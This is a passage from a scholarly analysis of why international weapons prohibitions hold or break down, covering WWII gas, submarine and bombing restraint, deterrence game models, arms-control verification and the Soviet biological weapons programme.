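Research on attacks on civilians offers a broader but less direct test. In *Targeting Civilians in War*, Alexander Downes (2008) found that governments were more likely to attack civilians when they were desperate to win a long war or wanted to annex territory. Seeing the enemy as barbaric explained little once he accounted for these motives. In *A Particular Difference*, Tanisha Fazal and Brooke Greene (2015) argued that scholars had been looking at the wrong kind of identity. They found that civilians were at greater risk in wars between European and non-European states than in other wars, a comparison they made because the early laws of war divided Europeans from everyone else.

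Their finding makes it harder to dismiss identity as an explanation, particularly for the colonial period. But attacks on civilians are an imperfect stand-in for gas attacks on soldiers, because an army needs no special weapon to kill civilians and almost any enemy can kill some in return. Downes's result on desperation may matter more here. Spain had just lost an army, Italy was facing a counter-attack, and Iraq feared that Iranian infantry would break its lines. These governments had little reason to fear retaliation in kind, but they also had a pressing reason to use gas.

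Identity may have its largest effect on bystanders. The American file of 1941 went to President Roosevelt and senior officials, and Wakabayashi is struck by how little concern for the Chinese he found in it, since Washington was condemning other Japanese atrocities at the time. At the Tokyo war crimes trials in August 1946, an American prosecutor presented evidence of Japan's gas attacks for two days. His superiors then sent him home without explanation, and the court heard no more about the attacks. Wakabayashi thinks the Allies found the subject awkward after Hiroshima, and after American officials had given members of Japan's biological warfare unit immunity in return for their data. He cannot explain the earlier silence. Indifference to Asian victims is one possible reason, though he does not prove it, and governments preparing for war with Japan had many other concerns.

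### Why the United States did not gas Japan in 1945

By 1945 American troops were fighting Japanese soldiers who hid in caves and tunnels and rarely surrendered. About 6,800 Americans died on Iwo Jima, which its civilians had left. Planners had studied using gas, which is heavier than air and sinks into caves, on the island, but Roosevelt is said to have rejected the idea.

On 29 May 1945, while thousands were still dying on Okinawa, General George Marshall, the army chief of staff, suggested to Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, that troops use gas on a limited scale on outlying islands. They would saturate an area, possibly with mustard gas, and wait until the defenders were too sick to fight. Marshall argued that gas was no less humane than the flamethrowers and white phosphorus the army was already using, and that troops need not use it near civilians. He expected public opposition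 but thought the government could deal with it. The army's chemical specialists had much larger plans. In a study that June, they considered gas attacks on Japanese cities and estimated that these might kill 5 million people.

Fear of Japanese retaliation should not have been a strong obstacle to American use of gas. American interviewers learned after the war that Japan's stocks were too small for extensive operations, that it needed its few remaining aircraft for suicide attacks, and that it had decided against using gas even to defend its own beaches. Japan had also been willing to overlook small local gas attacks, the kind Marshall had in mind. American officials did not know all of this in May 1945. They could still expect Japan to use gas against American troops or Chinese civilians, but they knew it could not gas American cities.

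The army also had too little gas in the Pacific for large attacks and would have needed months to ship more. In June 1943, Roosevelt had publicly promised that the United States would not use gas unless its enemies did so first. He died in April 1945, but Admiral William Leahy, the president's chief of staff, cited the pledge when Marshall raised the subject with the other service chiefs that June. President Truman never approved a change, and Japan surrendered before the invasion planned for November.

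Stigma probably mattered, because Roosevelt detested gas and his pledge had made that attitude national policy. But the effect was narrow, since American bombers burned Japanese cities in the same months, even though Roosevelt had called the bombing of civilians barbarous in 1939. Treaties did not clearly forbid those raids, and Japan could not bomb American cities in reply.

Japan could not retaliate in kind against American bombing, so it retaliated against prisoners. Morrow's draft opens with the city of Fukuoka, where a raid on 19 June 1945 destroyed 22 percent of the buildings. On 15 August, after hearing the emperor announce the surrender, officers there beheaded seventeen captured American airmen. They acted under a 1942 law that treated air raids on Japan as crimes. Their commander later testified that the law was supposed to frighten American mothers into opposing the war, but it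 did not stop the bombing. If inability to retaliate were all that mattered, the United States would have been as ready to use gas as to burn cities. It was less ready to use gas because a clear rule and a presidential promise prohibited it, and neither covered incendiary bombs.

Thomas Dolan's *Unthinkable and Tragic* (2013) draws on research into values that people treat as sacred to offer a psychological explanation for why a taboo can restrain leaders in some circumstances and give way in others. Most people refuse even to consider trading a sacred value for something ordinary, such as money or convenience. But when two sacred values conflict, they see the choice as tragic, weigh it seriously, and can accept either answer. A taboo on gas should therefore stop leaders from considering it when the only argument for it is efficiency. They may start to discuss using it if they come to believe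 that keeping the taboo means betraying another moral duty, such as protecting their own soldiers.

Marshall's proposal fits this account well. He was willing to consider gas, and he defended its use in moral terms, by comparing it with the cruelty of weapons already in use and by proposing to keep it away from civilians. The conflicting duty was to protect the men who would otherwise have to clear the caves. The theory explains why Marshall could raise the subject, but it does not by itself explain why the government left its policy unchanged. The pledge, the shortage of gas in the Pacific and the early end of the war also help explain that. The restraint of 1945 is an exception to the pattern, but it was under serious pressure for only a few months.

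American restraint with nuclear weapons has lasted much longer. Tannenwald examined it in Korea, Vietnam and the Gulf, and she adds the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq after 2001, in which the other side again had no nuclear weapons. She also cites Harald Müller's observation that small states without nuclear weapons have not become nearly as insecure as a theory based on power alone would predict. Most of them do not organize their defence around the danger of a nuclear attack, as they would have good reason to do if being unable to retaliate were enough to bring one on.

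### The wars in which nothing happened

A list of gas attacks on weak enemies makes the pattern look stronger than it is, because it leaves out the wars in which a state had gas but did not use it against an enemy that had none. The Soviet Union did not gas the Finns in the winter of 1939–40, though its army did badly at first. Germany did not use gas when it invaded Norway or Yugoslavia, and Italy did not use it against Greece, where its 1940 invasion failed. The United States did not use it in Korea. In 1919 Churchill, then Britain's war secretary, wrote that he strongly favoured using gas, by which he mainly meant tear gas, on "uncivilised tribes". British forces do not seem to have used gas when Iraq revolted the following year, though both explanations would predict that they would.

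This short list is already about as long as the table of violations, and a complete one would be longer, since historians rarely write about weapons that stayed in storage. To calculate a reliable rate of violation from these lists, we must first decide which wars count. Germany had little need of gas against Norway, and Greece and Norway both had Britain as an ally. If we exclude every war in which the attacker had no use for gas or feared the victim's allies, the share of wars with violations rises. But we would have to judge need and fear without letting the outcome influence us, which is difficult once we know it.

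Some wars are also hard to classify. In Vietnam the United States used tear gas and herbicides on a huge scale against enemies who could not reply in kind, and argued that the Geneva Protocol did not cover these chemicals. Japanese officers had made a similar argument about their irritant gases, with less justification. Whether the American use counts as a violation depends on whether one accepts the American reading of the Protocol, which most other governments rejected in a 1969 United Nations vote.

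States sometimes break prohibitions even against enemies who can retaliate in kind. In the First World War, the main armies in Europe kept using gas for more than three years although all of them could respond with it, and Germany began using it knowing that its enemies had a chemical industry, if a weaker one. An enemy's inability to retaliate does not always lead to a violation either, as Korea and the Pacific in 1945 show. But it does raise the risk, and the conduct of Japan and Iraq suggests that it does so substantially. The danger seems greatest when the attacker is in military trouble and the victims have neither masks nor an ally whose threats the attacker believes.

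## How does military culture affect which prohibitions hold?

When Britain and Germany went to war in September 1939, both had agreed not to sink merchant or passenger ships without first making sure the people aboard were safe, not to bomb undefended civilians, and not to use gas first. A German submarine broke the limit on sinking ships on the evening Britain declared war, and by October Germany was largely ignoring it in attacks on British shipping. The limits on bombing broke down in stages between May and September 1940. Neither country used gas against the other during the war.

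The same governments had made all three promises for the same war and expected all three kinds of attack to be militarily useful. *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II* (Legro 1994) attributed the difference to what each armed service believed about the right way to fight.

### How a service's beliefs affect restraint

An armed service cannot prepare for everything, so it has to choose which weapons to buy, which attacks to practise and which officers to promote. Legro argues that it chooses largely according to beliefs it already holds. Officers who share those beliefs rise and pass them on to their juniors. The service tends to ignore evidence that its preferred method is failing. A weapon it neglects looks less useful than it could be, because the service has not spent the money or time to make it effective.

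These choices limit what political leaders can do later. A prime minister who wants to attack the enemy this month has to choose from existing plans and equipment, and he relies on officers to tell him what will work. Legro expects leaders to rely on officers most when operations are complicated, few people outside the services understand them and time is short, as is usual in war.

Culture also affects how a service interprets accidents. A service whose culture favours a forbidden weapon tends to treat an enemy's stray bomb as deliberate, publicize it and press for retaliation. One whose culture dislikes the weapon will accept a weak excuse, censor the news and try to reassure the enemy. In Legro's theory, armed forces can restrain escalation as well as push for it, whereas political scientists had often assumed that all of them push for it once a war has begun.

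### What each theory predicted

In *Which norms matter?*, Legro measures a norm's strength by its specificity (how clear the rule is), durability (how long it has survived challenges) and concordance (how widely states agree on it). Of the three prohibitions, the submarine rule was the strongest on specificity and concordance. It specified exactly what a captain had to do before sinking a ship, and the major powers wrote it into law in London in 1930 and reaffirmed it in 1936, when other arms talks were collapsing. The treaty banning gas was also clear, but many governments had reserved the right to retaliate with gas. No treaty limited bombing, and Britain and Germany reached only an understanding as the war began. If the strength of the norm determined how long each limit lasted, the submarine limit should have lasted longest and the bombing limit should have failed first. The ban on gas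 did outlast the bombing limit, but the submarine limit failed before both.

The table shows how the three explanations apply to each country. Strategic interest means what a government should have done given its geography, its forces and the enemy's likely response.

| Case | Strength of the norm | Strategic interest | Military culture | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German submarines | Restraint | Restraint at first, to avoid provoking Britain and America | Violation | Liner sunk on 3 September 1939; limit largely abandoned by October |
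| British submarines | Restraint | Restraint, because Britain lived by sea trade | Restraint | Restraint until spring 1940 |
| German bombing | Little restraint | Restraint while Hitler hoped for peace with Britain | Restraint | No immediate reply to British raids in May 1940; mass bombing of London from September |
| British bombing | Little restraint | Unclear: Germany could hit back harder, but Britain had few other ways to attack | Violation | Raids on German towns from May 1940, on Berlin from August |
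| German gas | Some restraint | Restraint if Germany expected a reply | Restraint | No use in battle against Britain |
| British gas | Some restraint | Restraint if Britain expected a reply | Restraint | No use |

Strategic interest explains these cases better than norm strength does, though it is also the easiest of the three explanations to adjust after the fact. It most clearly fails to explain Germany's use of submarines.

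### Submarines

Hitler hoped to avoid a long war with Britain and any war with the United States. Unrestricted submarine attacks had helped bring the Americans into the First World War, so he ordered his submarine captains to follow the rules strictly. He also had little to gain from breaking them at once, because Germany had only about 26 ocean-going submarines, of which a third could normally be on patrol. Karl Dönitz, who commanded them, thought he needed 300.

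On the evening of 3 September, a young submarine captain named Lemp torpedoed the British passenger liner *Athenia* off Ireland, killing 112 people. His submarine was in no danger, but he said later that he had taken the liner for an armed cruiser because it was zigzagging without lights. According to Legro, the ship was neither zigzagging nor unlit, the evening was clear, and Lemp had come close enough to see that it had no guns.

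Legro attributes the mistake to Lemp's training. Dönitz had revived the doctrine of the previous war, which centred on attacking trade, and he taught his men to be aggressive and miss no opportunity. They had so little practice in distinguishing between targets that the navy had to issue instructions on the rules just before the war. When the news reached Berlin, Hitler and the head of the navy were sure that no German submarine was responsible, but Dönitz, who had trained the captains, thought one of them might well be.

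The Royal Navy built its plans around the battleship and looked down on the submarine as a weapon for weaker powers. It trained its submariners to gather intelligence and attack warships. In December 1939 the British submarine *Salmon* found the German liner *Bremen* 2,000 yards away. *Salmon* surfaced and ordered the liner to stop, as the law required, but had to dive when a German aircraft appeared. *Salmon*'s captain wrote that he considered himself bound by international law, which his superiors had specifically stressed. German captains had received similar orders, so orders alone do not explain the difference between the two navies' conduct.

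Two encounters are limited evidence, since a more careful German or a more reckless Briton could have reversed the outcomes. The following months provide better evidence. Britain treated the sinking of the *Athenia* as deliberate and took defensive measures, some of which went against the spirit of the rules. German submariners then used those measures to argue for unrestricted attacks. Britain abandoned the limit in the spring of 1940, although its navy still held such warfare in low regard. Culture explains who broke the rule first much better than why the other side followed, which looks more like ordinary reciprocity.

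### Bombing cities

The Royal Air Force believed that bombing an enemy's homeland could win a war. Hugh Trenchard, its chief for most of the 1920s, held that bombing's effect on morale outweighed the physical damage by twenty to one. He was known for keeping only officers who agreed with him, and he founded colleges that taught the doctrine to new officers. The German air force was formally independent, but it shared the outlook of a country that fought its wars on land. Its plans ranked destroying enemy aircraft first, supporting the army and navy second, and attacking the enemy's economy last.

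On the night of 11 May 1940, British bombers attacked Mönchengladbach, possibly without the cabinet's approval, and on 15 May the government approved a wider offensive. Germany did not retaliate. Hitler reportedly thought the early raids were the result of someone panicking during the battle for France. His bombers were busy supporting the army's advance, and Germany continued to show restraint towards British cities even after France fell.

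On 24 August 1940, twelve German bombers looking for aircraft factories and oil refineries east of London overshot and hit the capital, killing four people. Hitler had forbidden attacks on London, and he sent the crews to the infantry. The U-boat commander Fritz-Julius Lemp, by contrast, had received only a mild rebuke for sinking the liner *Athenia*. Churchill had good reason to suspect an accident, since the raid was so small, but he called for retaliation the next day and sent about a hundred bombers to Berlin. Germany began mass raids on London two weeks later.

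Churchill had been interested in bombing Berlin since July, so the accident may have been an excuse. Legro argues that the air force had shaped even that interest. Churchill had doubted for years that terrorizing civilians could win a war, and as late as 7 May 1940 he opposed unrestricted bombing because Britain had the weaker air force. After two months as prime minister, with the air force pressing its case, he wrote that he could see no way to win without a devastating bomber attack on Germany.

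But the British army had just escaped from Dunkirk without most of its equipment, and almost any prime minister would have turned to the bombers. Legro replies that Britain could have used them against the German invasion fleet or in the battle at sea. The air force's beliefs help explain why bombing cities seemed the obvious choice, but the defeat in France probably mattered as much.

Germany was also less restrained than this comparison suggests. German aircraft bombed Warsaw in September 1939 and Rotterdam on 14 May 1940, the day before the British decision. Historians disagree about whether these were lawful attacks on defended cities or terror raids.

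### Gas

Neither army wanted to fight with gas, and their reasons had little to do with morality. British officers remembered how civilian chemists had interfered in the First World War and how the companies that released the gas had enjoyed special privileges. Their regiments resembled social clubs and looked down on technical officers. The army put its director of artillery in charge of chemical warfare, but according to Legro, the artillerymen seemed to care more about their horses than their equipment. The air force was better suited to using gas, but it gave up gas rather than lose money for explosive and incendiary bombs.

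The German army believed in fast movement and encirclement. Gas slowed an advance and took up supply capacity. Using it in an attack also required central control, but the army left many decisions to junior commanders.

Both sides had plenty of excuses to start a gas war. In September 1939 Polish troops defending a bridge at Jasło killed several Germans with mustard gas. The German army assumed that the Polish high command had not ordered its use, and General Franz Halder, the chief of staff, stopped the foreign ministry from using the incident as propaganda. In the summer of 1941 German units reported five Soviet gas attacks. Twelve soldiers had mustard burns, but their superiors decided that perhaps a single gas bomb had fallen and otherwise ignored the reports.

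The worst accident happened at Bari, Italy, in December 1943. German bombers hit an American ship carrying 2,000 mustard bombs, and the gas spread through the harbour and over the town. Legro puts the civilian deaths at about 1,000, many of them from contaminated water and air. Although a German attack had released the gas, the Allies censored medical reports and tried to hide what had happened.

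At Anzio, a German shell hit an Allied chemical store and gas drifted towards the German lines. The Allied commander reportedly told his German counterpart, who accepted the explanation, that the release was an accident. The story comes from a British official who worked in wartime propaganda, so it deserves some caution.

### The case for retaliation

Fear of retaliation can explain much of the same evidence. In July 1941, after the Soviet Union captured a German gas manual, Germany announced that the manual was only a training guide and warned that it would respond if Moscow used the document as an excuse to start a gas war. Churchill's promise to defend the Soviet Union with gas alarmed his chiefs of staff, who thought it might lead to immediate chemical warfare and could not check Soviet reports of an attack. The Allies had brought the bombs at Bari to Italy so that they could retaliate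 if Germany used gas first.

Germany grew more cautious as it weakened. Early in 1945 its high command ordered chemical stocks moved out of the path of the advancing Allies and gave the shipments priority on scarce transport. In April an accident at a depot contaminated the land for twenty kilometres around. The armed forces then recommended telling the Allies where the stocks were, so that another accident would not give them a pretext to use chemical weapons, but Hitler refused. Germany also had the nerve agent tabun, which the Allies lacked, but German experts wrongly suspected that the Allies had it too.

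Poor preparation made both sides more afraid of gas warfare. In late 1940 British commanders in the Middle East heard that Italy might use gas in Ethiopia and suggested threatening to retaliate with gas. The War Office refused, partly because it doubted that Britain could carry out the threat, and ordered that any Italian gas attack receive no publicity. In 1942 the British army preferred to ignore Japan's use of gas in China because India was vulnerable to a similar attack.

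Legro accepts that the army weighed the risk to India, but argues that its culture shaped how it did so. By 1944 India was no longer at risk, yet the chiefs of staff still would not accept the evidence against Japan. Their refusal could also have been strategic, because they gave this opinion on 28 June, three weeks after the Normandy landings, when Allied troops were crowded into a small area and very exposed to gas.

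The two explanations can also work together, because military culture can change how strong the threat of retaliation must be for a prohibition to hold. In the first example of the repeated game, an unanswered violation was worth 5, and restraint required an army to give the next round a weight of at least 0.5. An army that has neglected gas expects to gain less from using it. If the gain from an unanswered attack falls from 5 to 3.5, the required weight falls to 0.2, and a much weaker threat is enough. If a service has built its plans around a weapon and expects a gain of 8, the required weight rises to about 0.71.

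The British army had neglected gas but had not firmly ruled out using it. In June 1940 its head, General Sir John Dill, proposed using mustard gas on German troops if they landed in Britain, and Churchill supported him.

### How well does the theory hold up?

In his 1994 article, Legro compared culture with three other theories of how wars escalate by accident. The first is "friction", Clausewitz's term for the chance and confusion that upset plans in battle. The second is the security dilemma, which leads each side to strike first because it fears that the other will. The third is traditional organization theory, which holds that all armed forces seek freedom of action and favour the offensive. In his table of seven situations, culture is right in all seven, traditional organization theory in three, and friction and the security dilemma in two each.

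Those numbers overstate the theory's success. One of the seven cases is the accidental sinking of the British submarine *Oxley* by another British submarine, which broke no prohibition. Legro counts it as a success for culture because the Royal Navy trained its crews to attack submarines. Without it, the score is six out of six against two each for the others, still a wide margin. A more serious problem is that fear of retaliation is not among the competing explanations. The security dilemma predicts that gas would spread because a surprise attack brings an advantage, whereas deterrence predicts restraint because the victim can retaliate. The score therefore doesn't show that culture explains the absence of gas better than deterrence does.

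Strategic position may also partly shape culture. Germany could not match the British battle fleet, so it had good reason to choose submarines, while Britain imported much of its food and had good reason to dislike submarine attacks on trade. Mansoor and Murray, in *The Culture of Military Organizations*, list geography and history among the main influences on what a service believes. They suggest that the Germans let the British escape at Dunkirk partly because the German army, used to land warfare, saw the coast as the end of the battlefield, while the British saw the sea as a route home.

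Legro's best reply to a purely geographical explanation concerns Japan, which the Royal Navy regarded as its most likely enemy until the late 1930s. Japan was an island that depended on shipping, and Britain couldn't afford enough battleships to fight it in the Pacific. Submarines would have been a cheap way to blockade it, but the navy never seriously considered using them. Mansoor and Murray's history of the Royal Navy also counts against the geographical explanation, because it shows the navy's habits changing while Britain remained an island. Nelson's captains acted on their own initiative, but their successors at Jutland in 1916 did not, and the navy then changed its habits again out of embarrassment.

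It is less certain whether an observer could have used the theory in 1938. Legro identifies a service's culture from its doctrine, plans, exercises and letters, most of which existed before the war, and from memoirs written later. But one service can contain several cultures. Germany's navy had a strong battleship tradition alongside its submarine one. Williamson Murray, in an earlier book on the German air force, argued that it emphasized strategic bombing, which Legro sees as only a minority view within the service. An observer would have had to predict which tradition would prevail. Dönitz's guess about the *Athenia* suggests that someone who knew the service well could sometimes do so.

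The theory works less well outside these two countries. The American navy also neglected submarine attacks on trade before the war, so its culture should have favoured restraint. Yet within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor, it received orders to wage unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan. Japan's dependence on shipping explains those orders much better than American naval culture does. Need also outweighed culture in two armies that used gas. The German army of 1915 was sceptical of gas until supporters of the weapon argued that it could break the stalemate in the trenches, and many Japanese field commanders in China had thought gas demeaning.

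Later research has found more support for the general claim that military habits affect how brutally armies fight. In *Absolute Destruction* (2006), the historian Isabel Hull traced the German army's destruction of the Herero people in South West Africa largely to its fixation on total victory, and less to orders or ideology from Berlin. Mansoor and Murray draw on her work and treat culture as something that can make war more or less brutal. But Hull's case concerns how an army treated people under its power, so it offers little evidence on whether culture can keep a particular weapon out of use.

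### Restraint without moral conviction

A prohibition can last because the people who would have to break it have no interest in doing so. If an army buys little gas equipment, promotes nobody for knowing about gas and leaves it out of its main plans, its officers will tell a leader who asks that gas is impractical and that something else would work better. In 1944 the British chiefs of staff, led by the air force, advised against giving up bomb loads for gas because they believed their explosives and incendiaries were working. They overestimated what the bombing was achieving, but their belief in it helped keep gas out of the war.

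When a service avoids a weapon because it thinks the weapon useless, outsiders may find this hard to distinguish from a taboo, since in both cases officers rarely propose using it. But the service may change its mind if a new design suits its style of fighting. The German army, for example, would have had one less major objection to a gas that did not slow an advance. Mansoor and Murray find that military cultures usually change slowly, even after defeat, which gives such a prohibition some stability. For the same reason, a treaty may not change the attitude of a service that already wants the weapon. The 1919 Treaty of Versailles forbade Germany to have submarines, but the navy's submarine tradition survived, and when the navy began building them again, they attracted some of its most ambitious officers.

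## Do prohibitions last longer when cheating can be detected?

States that use a banned weapon usually do so openly, but those that possess or develop one usually hide it. If states keep their promises because they expect to be caught if they cheat, bans on possession and development should depend on verification much more than bans on use do.

For a prohibition to last, other states have to detect violations and also respond in a way that leaves the violator worse off. The world soon knew about the sinking of the *Athenia* and Iraq's gas attacks on Iran, yet the violations continued.

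### How much delay a prohibition can stand

In the repeated game used to explain why states refrained from using gas, the victim notices a breach at once and retaliates in the next round. Suppose instead that a state cheats for k rounds before anyone finds out and responds. It gets T in each of those rounds and P in every later one, whereas it would get R in every round if it kept the rule.

1. In the first k rounds, the cheat gains T − R each time. The weights on these rounds add up to (1 − dᵏ)/(1 − d).
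2. In every later round it loses R − P. The weights on those rounds add up to dᵏ/(1 − d).

Restraint holds if the weighted gain is no larger than the weighted loss. Multiplying both sides by 1 − d gives:

(T − R)(1 − dᵏ) ≤ (R − P) × dᵏ

Collecting the terms in dᵏ then gives:

dᵏ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

When k is 1, this is the original condition. With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the threshold is 0.5. If d is 0.9, the condition holds for a delay of up to six rounds (0.9⁶ is about 0.53) but not seven (0.9⁷ is about 0.48).

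The rule can survive less delay when the weapon is more tempting. An army that has neglected gas and expects a payoff of 3.5 from an unanswered attack would keep the rule even with a delay of fifteen rounds. An army that has built its plans around gas and expects a payoff of 8 would break the rule if the delay were longer than three rounds.

A round has no fixed length, so the speed of detection matters relative to the time a violator needs to gain an advantage. A shipyard takes years to finish a battleship, so a spy who reports the work after six months still leaves other states time to respond. A laboratory can grow a dangerous quantity of bacteria in much less than six months.

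### Inspections that reveal too much

In principle, a state could let foreign inspectors look anywhere to prove that it was not building a weapon. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states refuse because the inspectors would also learn things useful to an attacker.

Their model has one state that might arm and another that watches it. In each round the first state can pay a cost, c, to try to build a weapon. The attempt succeeds with probability p, and everyone then knows about it. If it fails, the watching state detects it with probability q. An agreement saves the two sides an amount S by sparing them an arms race or a war, and the watching state can offer up to that amount as a reward for restraint. G is how much better off a newly armed state is than one that has been caught and punished. In simplified notation, an agreement can work without inspections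 if:

d × [p + q(1 − p)] × S ≥ d × p × G − c

The left side is the reward the cheating state expects to lose, since the agreement ends if its attempt succeeds or is detected. The right side is what it expects to gain by trying. Suppose d is 0.9, S is 10, G is 40 and c is 1. If each attempt has a 10 percent chance of success, the watching state must catch at least 21 percent of failed attempts. If the chance of success is 20 percent and nothing else changes, it must catch at least 61 percent, so a state that can arm quickly needs much closer watching.

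If a government's own spies and satellites cannot detect enough to deter cheating, it needs inspections that can. But the inspections must not reveal so much that the government would do better to attack. In some cases no level of inspection meets both requirements, and Coe and Vaynman expect no agreement.

The model also implies that if inspectors learned nothing useful to an attacker, some agreement would always be possible, however tempting the weapon. With perfect monitoring, a state that cheated would face the same response as it would have without an agreement, so the other side would risk nothing by signing. This assumes that governments act on what they detect. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a critic of arms control, argues that Washington is usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process. In an earlier case outside arms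 control, the Allies had detailed evidence of Japan's gas attacks in China and did nothing.

### The evidence from three periods

The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited large warships without inspections. Shipyards built battleships in the open over several years, so the British Admiralty expected to hear about a new one before long. Governments also discussed limits on armies and air forces but agreed on none. Factories that made civilian aircraft could quickly switch to bombers, so France insisted on inspections, which Britain refused. Coe and Vaynman found in cabinet papers that British war stocks had run dangerously low and that ministers feared inspectors would show France how little Britain's promise of help against Germany was worth.

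They also cite the Allied inspections of Germany after the First World War as evidence that intrusive monitoring could work. But those inspections had a large gap because the inspectors had no access to Soviet territory. The Treaty of Versailles forbade Germany to make or import chemical weapons. According to Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, German and Soviet units trained together with such weapons in the 1920s at a proving ground near Volsk, on the Volga.

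Iraq is their most detailed case. After the 1991 war, the United Nations required it to give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons under inspection. Iraq hid most of its biological programme until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family quarrel. By 1996 Iraq had suspended its forbidden programmes, but it kept obstructing inspectors. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that it was hiding weapons.

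Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, argue that Saddam obstructed inspections to protect himself. The CIA had infiltrated inspection teams while the United States was helping his opponents try to overthrow him. The Iraqi office that hid the weapons programmes also ran his personal security. Nearly all the inspections that Iraq obstructed were of sensitive sites such as his palaces and that office. In captured recordings, he and his officials discussed the danger to the regime.

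This explains the obstruction well. Coe and Vaynman also conclude that without the danger to Saddam, Iraq would have accepted full inspections and the 2003 war would not have happened. That is less convincing, because his removal had been official American policy since 1998, and the United States invaded even though inspectors who returned in late 2002 found no stocks of forbidden weapons.

During the Cold War, negotiators found a way to check for cheating without exposing too many military secrets. In the early 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union discussed banning land-based intermediate-range missiles, which travelled on mobile launchers that satellites could easily miss. The United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realized that it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its most secret factories. In the second round of talks, American officials proposed inspecting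 only one missile plant. They also devised a sensor that could show whether a missile leaving the plant was banned without revealing the design of the others. The two governments signed a treaty in 1987.

According to Coe and Vaynman, the arms races they studied account for about 40 percent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. The stakes were therefore large, but the figure doesn't show how much of this spending better inspections could have prevented. Weisiger (2024) notes in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* that adversaries have to be willing to negotiate before they can usefully discuss verification.

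Their theory also explains more about which agreements states make than about how long those agreements last. The naval treaties were easy to monitor, yet Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave, and the limits lapsed two years later. Better detection makes secret cheating harder, but it does not stop a government that is willing to quit openly.

### Which technologies are hard to inspect

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) examine how the technology affects this conflict between proof and secrecy. Nearly every weapons technology has some civilian counterpart, so they ask two questions about each one.

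Detecting cheating depends partly on how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses of a technology. That depends on the technology's physical features, how it is developed, how armed forces deploy it, and how fast a civilian version can become a weapon. A warship has heavy guns and armour that a freighter lacks, whereas the same plant can enrich uranium for a reactor or for a bomb. When the uses look alike, verification needs closer inspection.

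The other factor is how widely the technology is spread through the armed forces and the civilian economy, which Vaynman and Volpe call integration. An inspector at a nuclear plant learns little about a country's tanks or car industry, but one checking a more widely used technology may learn a great deal about other weapons and valuable commercial products. The table shows what they expect from each combination.

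| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Best prospects for agreement (long-range missiles since 1970) | Agreements that rely on spying or limited inspections (warships, aircraft) |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Agreements are possible with intrusive inspections (nuclear material) | Agreements usually fail (cyber weapons, anti-satellite weapons) |

They expect artificial intelligence to fall in the bottom right-hand cell.

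Their best evidence comes from space weapons, because the technology changed while the rivals stayed the same. In the 1960s American intelligence could easily tell scientific satellites from orbiting weapons, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit without providing for inspections there. By the late 1970s a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. American and Soviet negotiators tried and failed three times between 1978 and 1989 to ban anti-satellite weapons. The Soviets kept asking to include the American Space Shuttle in the ban, and the Americans could not find a way to prove that it was harmless. American officials also feared that inspections would expose their most sensitive space systems.

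Two papers co-written by Jane Vaynman give different reasons why the superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964 but limited their long-range missiles in 1972. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe point out that Soviet space rockets and military missiles had once shared boosters and launch sites, but by the early 1970s the missiles stood in underground silos and looked different. Both changes probably helped, since sharper satellite pictures would have been of little use if the two kinds of rocket had still looked the same.

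Vaynman and Volpe assessed 24 technologies in 29 periods. They found strong support for their theory in 23 periods, moderate support in one, and neither support nor contradiction in five. These results are weaker evidence than the count suggests, because they judged both the technologies and the degree of support themselves. Some of their predictions are also loose enough to fit either an agreement or a failure to reach one. For technologies that are hard to tell apart but have few uses, they count both the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the failed missile talks of 1964 as strong support.

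### The biological convention and the Soviet programme

The United States announced in November 1969 that it was ending its biological weapons programme, and destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972. Leitenberg recounts in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* that Britain, which had already given up its own programme, proposed a treaty. The Soviet Union opposed it at first but changed its position in 1971. The resulting convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

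Around the time it accepted the treaty, the Soviet government decided to enlarge its germ weapons programme. Soviet scientists had worked on such weapons since the 1920s, using microbes found in nature. According to Zilinskas, the government decided between 1969 and 1971 to start a second programme, which would use genetic engineering to create bacteria and viruses better suited to war.

According to *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, five military facilities and nearly 50 scientific institutes and production plants took part in the Soviet biological weapons program. Many worked under the cover of the Academy of Sciences, the ministries of health and agriculture, or Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian pharmaceutical organization. Western governments learned the program's full scale only after senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992.

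The convention entered into force in 1975, fourteen years before the defection of 1989. If each round of the repeated game lasted a year and the threshold were 0.5, the fear of being caught would have restrained Soviet leaders only if their d were above 0.95. The real numbers are unknown, but a delay that long would weaken almost any threat.

Suspicion arose earlier, after anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed more than sixty people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and the United States had no right under the convention to inspect the site. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had violated the convention and ordered it stopped. Russian officials later went back to denying the violation, and outsiders still cannot enter the military institutes. NTI's *Russia Biological Overview* reports considerable uncertainty about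 how much of the programme Russia has dismantled.

The lack of inspectors made this cheating much easier, but it does not explain why the Soviet Union cheated when the United States and Britain apparently did not. Zilinskas points to how the Soviet Union viewed its foreign rivals and to ambitious biologists. Soviet biology had fallen behind, and the field's leaders promised the state new weapons to win its support for genetic engineering.

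The lack of inspections may also have encouraged Soviet leaders to believe that the Americans were cheating. In the late 1960s the United States ran a disinformation campaign falsely implying that it had a secret biological programme. *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, from the Federation of American Scientists, reports that Leitenberg and Zilinskas consider this "a horrendous mistake" and think it may have strengthened a Soviet belief that the American programme had never ended. Inspectors might have reassured Moscow, although a government that expected deception might not have trusted them.

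### The chemical convention

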